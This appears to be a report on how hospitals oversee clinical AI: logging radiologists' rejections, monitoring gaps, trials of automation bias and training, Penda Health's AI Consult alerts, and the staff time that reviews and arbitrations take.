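Radiologists who reject an AI finding often leave no record that can be analysed. Carey reports a pilot project by Peter Mildenberger to add a feedback function to PACS, the systems hospitals use to store and view medical images, so that radiologists can formally reject a finding. Sergey Morozov, an AI consultant who described the project at a congress, added that "there should be somebody who will check what's actually rejected".

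Harvey estimated that radiologists see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of reports, many of them harmless. At 1,000 scans a month, this would produce as many as 50 to 100 rejections to check. Harvey thinks they should all be reported and collected, since the trend matters more than any single case, but few are at present. Some suppliers offer no easy way to send feedback, and a busy radiologist is unlikely to search the documentation for an email address. Harvey noted that the published reports would therefore make AI in radiology look incredibly safe.

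Some radiologists at the congress also feared that a recorded disagreement could count against them. If a department used the log to judge individuals, they would have an incentive to stop filling it in, and the count of rejections would fall for reasons unrelated to the AI. Even a complete log would contain only the errors radiologists had noticed.

Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, assessed preparations for AI at George Eliot Hospital, a district hospital in England. They scored two AI projects against a checklist they had developed from the problems they met there. One project detected fractures on X-rays, and the other helped with reading prostate scans.

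| Part of the checklist | Fracture AI at launch | Prostate AI at the start of its pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Information governance and ethics | 100% | 100% |
| Clinical safety and accountability | 86% | 71% |
| Local validation and performance | 67% | 50% |
| Workforce readiness | 60% | 40% |
| Monitoring, evaluation and stop rules | 40% | 20% |

The hospital had completed its data-protection work but had few arrangements for noticing drift or deciding when to switch the software off. When the fracture AI and a clinician disagreed, staff were unsure whom to tell. The hospital set up monitoring only in reaction to problems. Members of the team that ran the projects scored their own work in hindsight, without an independent check, and the monitoring section has only five items. The low scores are still credible because the team had little reason to make its own work look worse.

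Other evidence suggests that such gaps are common. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) summarises a review of 12 studies. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the AI after launch. Yesil's conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent" is too strong, because researchers may leave routine monitoring out of a paper about something else. El Arab and colleagues searched specifically for work on AI after development and found examples. In a study by Thomas and colleagues, consultants gave second readings after launch, and staff tracked patients who came back, looked for the causes of errors and compared versions of the software.

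*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of their AI tools, and that this work is rarely funded and even more rarely required. Often, nobody has a clear duty to monitor and correct a system, which Agyei (2026) calls an "accountability vacuum" in *Beyond the algorithm*. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* adds that feedback from clinicians may never reach the people with authority to change the software. Michigan's nurses had a committee to complain to, which may partly explain why their complaints led to action within weeks.

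Gaube and colleagues offer an example of a clearer division of work for software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. A senior radiologist audits individual decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift. The hospital sets aside time for the reviews and gives front-line radiologists a way to contact the senior radiologist. Under this arrangement, an alarm from a control chart would go to a named person who could pull the relevant scans and compare them.

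### People and thresholds compared

A fair comparison would test reviewers and an automated threshold on the same model faults, then record which faults each found, how quickly, and with how many false alarms. No study appears to have done this. El Arab and colleagues found that trials of monitoring systems are largely absent and that the few direct studies of live monitoring come mostly from radiology departments in wealthy countries.

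Even without such a trial, the case for thresholds is strong when a moderate change is spread over many clinicians, because nobody who reads 10 scans a month can see a disagreement rate rise from 3% to 5%. The sepsis episode shows that people can find a fault that disrupts their work, though a chart might have revealed it sooner. This supports using software to detect systematic errors and people to investigate them, but only for faults that change something the software counts. Researchers found the sepsis model's missed cases by comparing its predictions with what had happened to tens of thousands of patients, not through complaints or an alarm, so a hospital that relies on thresholds still needs the regular local tests that Clauser recommends.

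## Whether training makes reviewers better at catching errors

Local tests and control charts can reveal a failing model, but they don't help a radiologist who is looking at a single wrong answer. Hospitals usually rely on training for that, and the European duty of AI literacy assumes that it works. "Training" can mean four different things:

- general AI literacy, which is a course on how models work and how to question their output
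- a warning that a system makes errors, or how often it makes them
- practice on cases where the AI is known to fail, with feedback on each answer
- experience in the clinical task itself, such as years of reading X-rays.

A hospital can arrange a course or print a warning within weeks, whereas clinical experience takes years.

### A 20-hour course in AI literacy

Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on each case alongside their usual resources, but did not have to.

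The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the model's advice unaltered and the other half to receive advice with planted errors on three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then scored the answers. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

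| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so if the planted errors affected only the other three, reasoning scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. After their chest X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues suggested that giving advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. The physicians in Qazi's study could choose whether to consult the advice, but the errors still misled them.

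Physicians who took the course were still susceptible to wrong advice, but the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), specifies that all participants would complete the training first.

To measure the course's benefit, researchers would need to compare trained and untrained physicians, giving half of each group sound advice and the other half flawed advice. The trial would also have to be large. With 22 physicians in each of the four groups, the estimate of that benefit would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the trial could easily fail to detect it even if the course halved the harm.

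In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from any source has this effect. The chest X-ray experiment, in which the label on wrong advice made no difference to accuracy, supports their claim. Still, a model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a colleague's mistake usually affects a few patients.

They also argued that uniform scepticism is the wrong remedy. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a physician follows all the right answers but corrects only 2 of the 10 wrong ones. The physician is then right in 92 cases. After a course that teaches distrust, the physician corrects 5 of the wrong answers but also rejects 10 of the right ones and gets half of those 10 wrong, which lowers the total to 90. Because the physician can catch more of the AI's errors and still diagnose fewer cases correctly, a test of training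 has to include cases where the AI is right.

### Warnings about error

Warning reviewers about AI errors is far cheaper than putting them through a course. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings in three experiments on university students and online volunteers, none of whom were recruited as clinicians. Participants imagined they were diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether images of tissue had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 images and was wrong on ten, which all had the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

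The table shows how often participants misclassified images with that mix. The volunteers' figures are averages across two versions of the task.

| Participants | What they read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 175 students | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 175 students | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
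| 198 volunteers | Nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| 198 volunteers | AI is "not infallible" and can be biased | 17% | 14% |

The warnings roughly halved the errors students made with the AI. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the AI's risk of error rather than its accuracy, but the difference between the groups given these two warnings could be due to chance. The differences among the students after the AI was switched off could also be due to chance.

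A warning did not remove the AI's influence. In the third experiment, with 243 volunteers, people who had read the warning and used the AI still made more errors on these images than people who worked alone. Ignorance of the AI's errors did not fully explain the problem either. The students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, yet they followed its wrong advice most often.

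Volunteers read the warning just before a task that took about 14 minutes. A clinician who sees the same sentence every day may stop noticing it, as many do with drug alerts. The images were also so easy that people who rejected correct advice could still classify them correctly, so the experiments could not measure the downside of scepticism that concerned Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

A warning could be more useful if it identified the doubtful answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. As before, the physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult a model, this time ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each answer, a traffic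 light and a numerical rating, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

The group with the ratings scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Both groups had AI training, so the ratings helped beyond what the training provided. The trial did not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. Other models may also recognise errors planted by researchers more easily than natural ones, which they might make themselves.

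### Practice on known failures

Gaube and colleagues proposed that clinicians work through a library of selected cases before they use a new system, to learn where it does well and where it fails. Their results suggest including X-rays with an abnormality in a place that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, because wrong advice did particular damage on those. Physicians also felt less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, so practice might teach them to treat doubt as a reason to look again.

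The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. It also advises clinicians to pause when the AI's output conflicts with what they find at the bedside. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's limits with a chatbot exercise. No trial appears to have compared clinicians who practised on an AI's known failures with clinicians who did not.

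Practice at catching errors could also lead clinicians to reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed its advice less, and other work in which people who had seen an algorithm err became too reluctant to use it. A practice set should therefore also include sound advice, with feedback for clinicians who wrongly reject it.

Rare errors are also difficult to train for. A practice set with one missed cancer in nearly 1,600 normal results, as in the earlier screening example, would be useless, so the set has to contain many more errors. Readers trained on it may look less carefully when they return to ordinary work.

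### Alerts and coaching at Penda Health

The most detailed evidence on feedback comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes each time they finish a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe its three responses:

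- Green means no concern, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing but can leave the plan unchanged.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, so Njeri listened to his heart and heard an abnormal sound. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

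Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. The software also ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

#### What active support changed

For the first month, clinicians had some initial training but no continuing support. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the last check of at least one section still found a serious problem. At the start this was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. Penda then introduced several kinds of support:

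- A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others and explained the assistant's strengths and limits.
- Teaching sessions covered real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved care.
- Clinicians received their own left-in-red rate and saw how they ranked among their colleagues.
- Managers publicly recognised those who used the assistant well.

The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at 40% among the others. Independent physicians rated a sample of the notes and found that clinicians with the assistant made 4% fewer treatment errors than the others in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% fewer in the following seven weeks. For diagnostic errors, the reduction grew from 6% to 16%. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its alert thresholds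 during the first month.

Clinicians who had the assistant also triggered fewer serious alerts over time. The share of visits in which any section's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% with the assistant, but stayed at 45–50% without it. Changes to the thresholds can't explain this, since the same software checked both groups. The clinicians had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them. Part of the improvement may be in record-keeping, because a note without vital signs triggers a red alert even if the clinician measured them.

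The support did not work for everyone. Among the clinicians who responded best to alerts, at the 10th percentile, the left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero. Among those who responded worst, at the 90th percentile, the rate rose again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians had disengaged. Showing clinicians their rank may therefore be least effective for the ones who most need to change.

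#### Following the AI or checking it

Penda's coaching taught clinicians to act on the AI's warnings, not to catch its mistakes. When a clinician correctly rejects a mistaken red alert, the visit stays red and the clinician falls in the ranking. The programme also gave clinicians no obvious reason to question a green light. Yet the physician reviewers found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final treatment check was green, and a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the final diagnosis check was green. The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that many errors went unflagged.

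Records from an earlier version of the assistant, which clinicians had to ask for advice, show why its output needs checking. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found harmful advice in 115. In 67 of those, the advice appeared in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters, but this general reluctance to revise did not keep harmful advice out.

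#### The randomised trial

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026), focused on patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and added no incentives to use it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant. Either difference could be due to chance. A co-author told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

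An expert panel rated the clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans higher with the assistant. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases, at least 521 of which were among the 805 alerts they did not fully follow.

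On serious alerts, clinicians at these clinics failed to follow good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. Training them to be more suspicious of all the AI's output would probably have made matters worse, as Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would expect.

### Clinical experience and the loss of skill

Experience in the clinical task gives some protection against wrong advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested people interpreting X-rays before and after they saw an AI's decision and heat map. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, both overall and among students. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall, but by 9.6 points among students.

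*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical* also reports a very large protective effect for level of training (odds ratio 0.09) in its simulation with breast-imaging residents, but only 20 residents took part and they read descriptions instead of images. In the chest X-ray experiment, 42% of emergency and internal medicine physicians failed to reject either piece of wrong advice, compared with 28% of radiologists. Within each group, however, years of experience did not significantly predict who was susceptible. In the earlier mammography experiments, very experienced readers also followed wrong advice, though less often than beginners.

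If clinical skill helps people catch errors, losing that skill would make human review a weaker safeguard. The main evidence of such a loss is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, and Sánchez found no other direct evidence. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that points out possible polyps during the examination. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. They measured how often 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

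The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. If the patients were similar in both periods, the endoscopists missed adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed. For example, once they had the AI, endoscopists may have worked without it mainly in particular kinds of cases. Seasonal or other changes at the centres could also have contributed. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill, so they may instead have become less attentive when working without the AI.

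*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective Norwegian trial, describes the evidence on whether AI improves or weakens endoscopists' skills as scarce. The trial measures how often endoscopists find at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national registry records this rate, so a hospital could compare it over time for procedures done without AI and would not need a special study.

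People can also learn an AI's mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, volunteers who had read no warning still misclassified 28% of the images that the AI had got wrong, even after it was switched off. They had passed a practice test, so they knew how to classify images correctly, but the AI had changed how they applied that skill. A clinician who has learned a model's errors in this way will be poor at judging that model.

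The results from Penda and Poland seem to conflict, because Penda's clinicians improved while using AI and the Polish endoscopists got worse without it. The order of work may explain the difference. Penda's clinicians wrote their own notes before receiving criticism, so each visit gave them practice and feedback. The endoscopists had help while they searched and may have practised searching less. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the Penda study did not end with a period without the assistant, so it is unclear whether its clinicians kept what they had learned.

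### What content and amount of training the evidence supports

The evidence does not support any particular number of hours of training. The 20-hour course had no untrained comparison group, while a two-sentence warning helped volunteers on a simple task. Instructions do not prevent automation bias, as Parasuraman and Manzey rightly concluded, but they may reduce it. A hospital could reasonably begin with a short statement of how often its own system is wrong and in what kinds of cases, displayed where clinicians use the system.

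Practice should get more time than lectures, although the evidence for this is indirect. Clinicians would record their own answer, see the AI's advice and then learn which was right. The cases should mix sound advice with the system's known failures, so that clinicians who always accept the advice and those who always reject it both score poorly. The set also needs enough cases with wrong advice to identify clinicians who need help. With 25 such cases, the margin of error on a clinician's rate of accepting wrong advice would be up to about 20 percentage points. If the advice is wrong in one case out of five, that requires 125 cases in total, which a department could spread over a year.

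Penda's experience suggests that support should continue after the launch and include personal feedback. A hospital that copies Penda's ranking should also give credit for rejecting wrong advice. It could have clinicians do some cases without AI and track their results to protect their clinical skills, though no trial has shown that this prevents skill loss.

An AI literacy course may satisfy the European duty without making anyone better at catching errors. A hospital could test whether the course helps by randomly choosing which staff take it first, then giving everyone the same mix of sound and flawed AI advice before the rest take it.

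## How much staff time the reviews take

A course takes clinicians away from their work once, whereas flagged cases take some of their time every day. The basic sum is:

staff time = cases × share flagged × minutes per review × people per review

If software flags 1% of 10,000 mammograms and one radiologist spends two minutes on each flag, the reviews take 200 minutes. A panel of three would use 600 minutes of staff time on the same flags.

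The time spent per useful result also depends on how many flags are false:

reviews per true finding = 1 ÷ positive predictive value

At a positive predictive value of 10%, reviewers examine ten flags for each true finding, and at 1% they examine a hundred. Reviewers in the Cross-Check programme examined fewer than two flags for each missed diagnosis, while the external radiologist who reviewed 5,289 chest X-rays examined more than 110 for each one.

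*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* does this kind of calculation for heart monitors implanted under the skin. In a clinic with 600 patients, monitors without AI would produce 5,078 alerts a year that need no action. Staff would spend 956 hours reviewing them, at a cost of $50,399. Monitors with AI would produce 2,110 such alerts, which would take 397 hours and cost $20,929. Each alert takes about 11 minutes to review in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from fewer alerts.

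### Time per alert in Germany and Aberdeen

In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists using the AI software spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those that triggered the safety net. At 99 seconds each, the 2,233 alerts would take about 61 hours, or roughly 18 minutes for each of the 204 cancers found.

This estimate is rough because the total depends on the mean reading time, which a few very long readings can raise far above the median. For examinations tagged as normal, the mean was 39 seconds, more than twice the median. If the ratio was the same for safety-net examinations, the alerts took about 150 hours, or 44 minutes per cancer. However, the 99 seconds include the first look that the radiologist would have taken anyway.

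Later assessment takes much longer than reviewing the alerts. The German study did not measure this time, but *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) gives figures for Norway. Consensus discussions there lasted 2 minutes 12 seconds on average, and breast centres schedule about an hour of one radiologist's time for each recalled woman. The table applies these times to the German alerts and assumes that three radiologists attend each consensus conference.

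| Step | Cases | Radiologists' time | Time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the examination and the alert | 2,233 | 61 hours | 18 minutes |
| Consensus conference | 1,077 | 118 hours | 35 minutes |
| Tests after recall | 541 | 541 hours | 2 hours 39 minutes |

The total is about three and a half hours of staff time per cancer, three-quarters of it after recall. But the German programme did not hold noticeably more conferences or recall more women with the AI than without it, so these hours did not add to its overall workload.

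Eisemann and colleagues could not time the readings done without the software, so whether it saved reading time overall is unknown. Radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal quickly, but they might have read such easy images quickly without the tag. The AI tagged 154,891 examinations as normal in the group read with its help, so saving just a second and a half on each would make up for the 61 hours spent on the alerts.

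The researchers also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations tagged as normal. Reading work would fall by 56.7% and consensus conferences by 19%. The programme would miss the cancers that radiologists had found in these examinations, but it would still find 16.7% more cancers than without AI.

In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues timed the extra reviews with a stopwatch. The readers settled 63% of the 1,345 cases within 30 seconds and about 90% within a minute. If each review lasted the midpoint of its time band, the reviews took about 12 hours in total. With two or three readers at each review, that is 24 to 35 hours of staff time, or roughly two to three hours for each of the 11 extra cancers. Ordinary double reading took about as long, 1.7 to 3.4 hours per cancer, if each reading lasted 30 to 60 seconds.

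The Aberdeen readers examined 122 flags for each cancer found. Such a low positive predictive value is manageable if reviewers can dismiss false flags quickly. The readers recalled fewer than 1% of the women whose cases they settled within 30 seconds, but 31% of those whose cases took two to five minutes. Quick dismissals save time but could harm patients if they are wrong, and follow-up has not yet shown that they were correct.

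### Fewer readings but more arbitrations

The Aberdeen reviews added work to double reading, whereas replacing the second reader with AI removes some of that work. Warren and colleagues counted the readings this saved at the two London centres and the arbitrations it added.

| | Readings by people, without AI | With AI | Arbitrations, without AI | With AI | Change in arbitrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
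| Centre 1, which arbitrates disagreements | 46,038 | 23,019 | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
| Centre 2, which arbitrates every suggested recall | 45,166 | 22,583 | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |

Arbitrations rose less at the second centre because it already arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall.

Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes as long as five readings, and report that the AI reduced reading time by 40%. Their result follows if one takes the 45,602 readings saved, subtracts five for each of the 1,834 extra arbitrations, and divides by the original 91,204 readings. But the original workload also included 3,449 arbitrations. A full comparison has to count these too:

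saving = (readings saved − *k* × extra arbitrations) ÷ (original readings + *k* × original arbitrations)

Here *k* is the number of readings that take as long as one arbitration. If *k* is 5, the saving is 34%, not 40%. The correction also removes most of the difference between the centres, whose savings the paper gives as 36% and 44%. In the companion study of five British services, Kelly and colleagues do count arbitrations on both sides of the comparison. They find a saving of 32%, after including the women whose mammograms the AI could not process and who still needed two human readers.

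The next table shows how the saving at the London centres changes with the assumption.

| Readings equal to one arbitration (*k*) | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 5 | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| 10 | 19% | 24% | 22% |
| 20 | −4% | 12% | 6% |

The figure of five comes from a British study published in 2005, in which an arbitration averaged 132 seconds and a single reading averaged 25 seconds. If two people each spend 132 seconds on an arbitration, it takes as much staff time as about 10.6 readings, and the saving falls to about 21%. In the Norwegian measurements, a reading takes 41 seconds on average, and a consensus discussion among two or three radiologists takes as much staff time as about eight readings. At that ratio, the London centres would save 26%. They would save nothing if an arbitration took as much staff time as 25 readings.

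A Swedish estimate is more favourable. Hall (2023), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests AI is Equivalent to Radiologists for Double Reading*, reports the researchers' estimate that replacing one radiologist would save 100,000 readings per 100,000 women and add 1,562 consensus discussions. The first London centre had about 5,500 extra arbitrations per 100,000 women, and the second had about 2,500. If each discussion counts as five readings, the extra Swedish discussions would offset less than 8% of the readings saved. If they also correspond to the 21% rise in abnormal findings that Hall reports, the overall saving is about 39%. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports that the AI also reduced workload and increased consensus discussions when it replaced one reader in practice.

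The number of people on a panel can affect staff time as much as the number of cases. De Vries and colleagues simulated using AI in two ways. It replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall, and it flagged cases that the readers had passed as normal. This would reduce human readings by 31% if one person reviewed each flagged case, 25% if two did and 19% if three did.

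### From saved minutes to staff posts

Even a large percentage saving in reading time may free few radiologists, because reading mammograms is a small part of their job. Hovda and colleagues estimate that screen reading takes up 6.5 of the 70.7 full-time radiologist posts at Norway's 16 breast centres. They deliberately allow one minute per reading, which is more than the measured average. Replacing one of the two readers would save 3.3 posts, or 4.5% of the radiologists' total work. The largest centre would save about a third of a post.

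More recalls could cancel this saving. Tests after recall already take 6.2 posts, nearly as many as screen reading, and would take 10.8 if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%. The saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.9%. Trials so far suggest that recalls rise only slightly or not at all, so Norway would probably keep most of the saving. However, a badly set threshold could raise recalls enough to cause a loss.

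Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* that saved minutes reduce spending only if they change something the hospital pays for, such as overtime or staffing. If the time saved equals a third of a post but is spread over several radiologists, it may shorten a backlog without reducing the wage bill.

### Investigating a suspected model error

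When a radiologist settles a flagged case, the work ends with a decision about one patient. Investigating a suspected systematic model error involves many patients, and it is hard to predict how long it will take. Staff have to:

1. pull the suspect cases and a comparison group from the records
2. establish what the correct answer was in each
3. look for a cause, such as a new scanner, a software update or a change in the patients
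4. contact the vendor, agree on a correction and test it.

Establishing the correct answer can take the longest. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months. Patients' outcomes were usually available within hours or days in acute care, but took weeks in imaging and diagnostics. Experts can reread the images sooner, but this takes up their time.

Suppose the monthly disagreements on 1,000 scans rise from 30 to 50, as in the earlier control-chart example, and rereading a scan takes ten minutes. One radiologist could settle the 50 disputed cases in about 8 hours. If two radiologists independently reread them for an investigation, they would need about 17 hours of staff time. To find out whether colleagues have also been accepting wrong answers, the two would have to reread cases on which the AI and the first radiologist agreed. Rereading 200 of those would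 take another 67 hours. Searching for a cause would add to these totals.

False alarms also take staff time. If the department with 50 control charts needed four hours to rule out each month's false alarm, its staff would spend about 50 hours a year on false alarms.

An investigation can also save time later. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI silently at two London screening services, using thresholds set on images from about eight years earlier. The AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the team adjusted the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. One aim was to keep predicted arbitrations below two and a half times the number with human readers alone. If the AI had been in use with the original thresholds, arbitrators would have had to review the extra flags.

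Very few published studies measure how many hours these reviews take or how much they cost. Wang and Wang examined AI in hospital documentation, scheduling and similar work, and found no estimate of monitoring costs that other hospitals could adopt. They cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported implementation costs and 57% reported operating costs.

An example from UW Health, an American hospital system, shows what the work involves but not how long it takes. UW Health uses software that drafts notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. After a change to a template, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. Staff who monitored the software with dashboards and weekly reviews found the drop. They then had to redesign the template, retrain clinicians and change the introduction for new users.

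Figures for staff time may be missing from the literature partly because hospitals do little of this work. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, experts described monitoring that was mostly improvised. The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the hospital started by checking each model once a year. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* advises hospitals to decide beforehand who will check a model, how often, and who will retrain it if needed. Otherwise this upkeep has to compete with new projects for the team's time.

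### Who does the reviews

Total hours can hide a shift of work from one group of staff to another. Kelly and colleagues note that some British services let radiographers read screening mammograms but not arbitrate. In Aberdeen, a pool of only five senior readers, each with at least five years' experience, handled the extra reviews. Replacing the second reader with AI may therefore free radiographers but give scarce senior staff more work.

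At the first London centre, the 1,267 extra arbitrations would take 93 hours of arbitrators' time if two people each spent 132 seconds on every case. The AI would save 160 hours of second readings if each reading took 25 seconds, or 262 hours if each took 41 seconds. The centre would save time overall, but its arbitrators would have more than twice as much arbitration to do.

Alerts outside radiology also take staff time. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* assumes a quarter of a full-time nurse's hours for a planned system that would flag cancer patients at high risk of needing acute care. The nurse would triage the alerts and advise patients. Published data on similar alerts suggest that staff resolve 52% in under five minutes and another 36% in five to ten.

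A dedicated shift can protect time for resolving disagreements. Virarkar, Altintas Taslicay and colleagues studied one at a radiology unit that analyses scans for clinical trials (*Impact of a dedicated consult shift on reducing time to resolution*, 2026). From 2023, an imaging specialist watched a dashboard of unresolved diagnostic disagreements and alerted the consultant on duty, who evaluated each case immediately. The median time to resolution fell from 20.9 days to 5.0, and the mean from 101 days to 33.

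The shift probably helped, but the study compared different years, and the most recent cases had less time to build up long delays. The researchers measured delay, not staff hours, and do not say that AI had flagged the disagreements. The unit recorded 1,245 disagreements between 2017 and 2025, fewer than three a week on average, so a consultant could probably combine this duty with other work. A screening centre with dozens of flags a day would need a longer shift. An average delay of 33 days would also be far too long for a suspected blood clot or a bleed in the brain.
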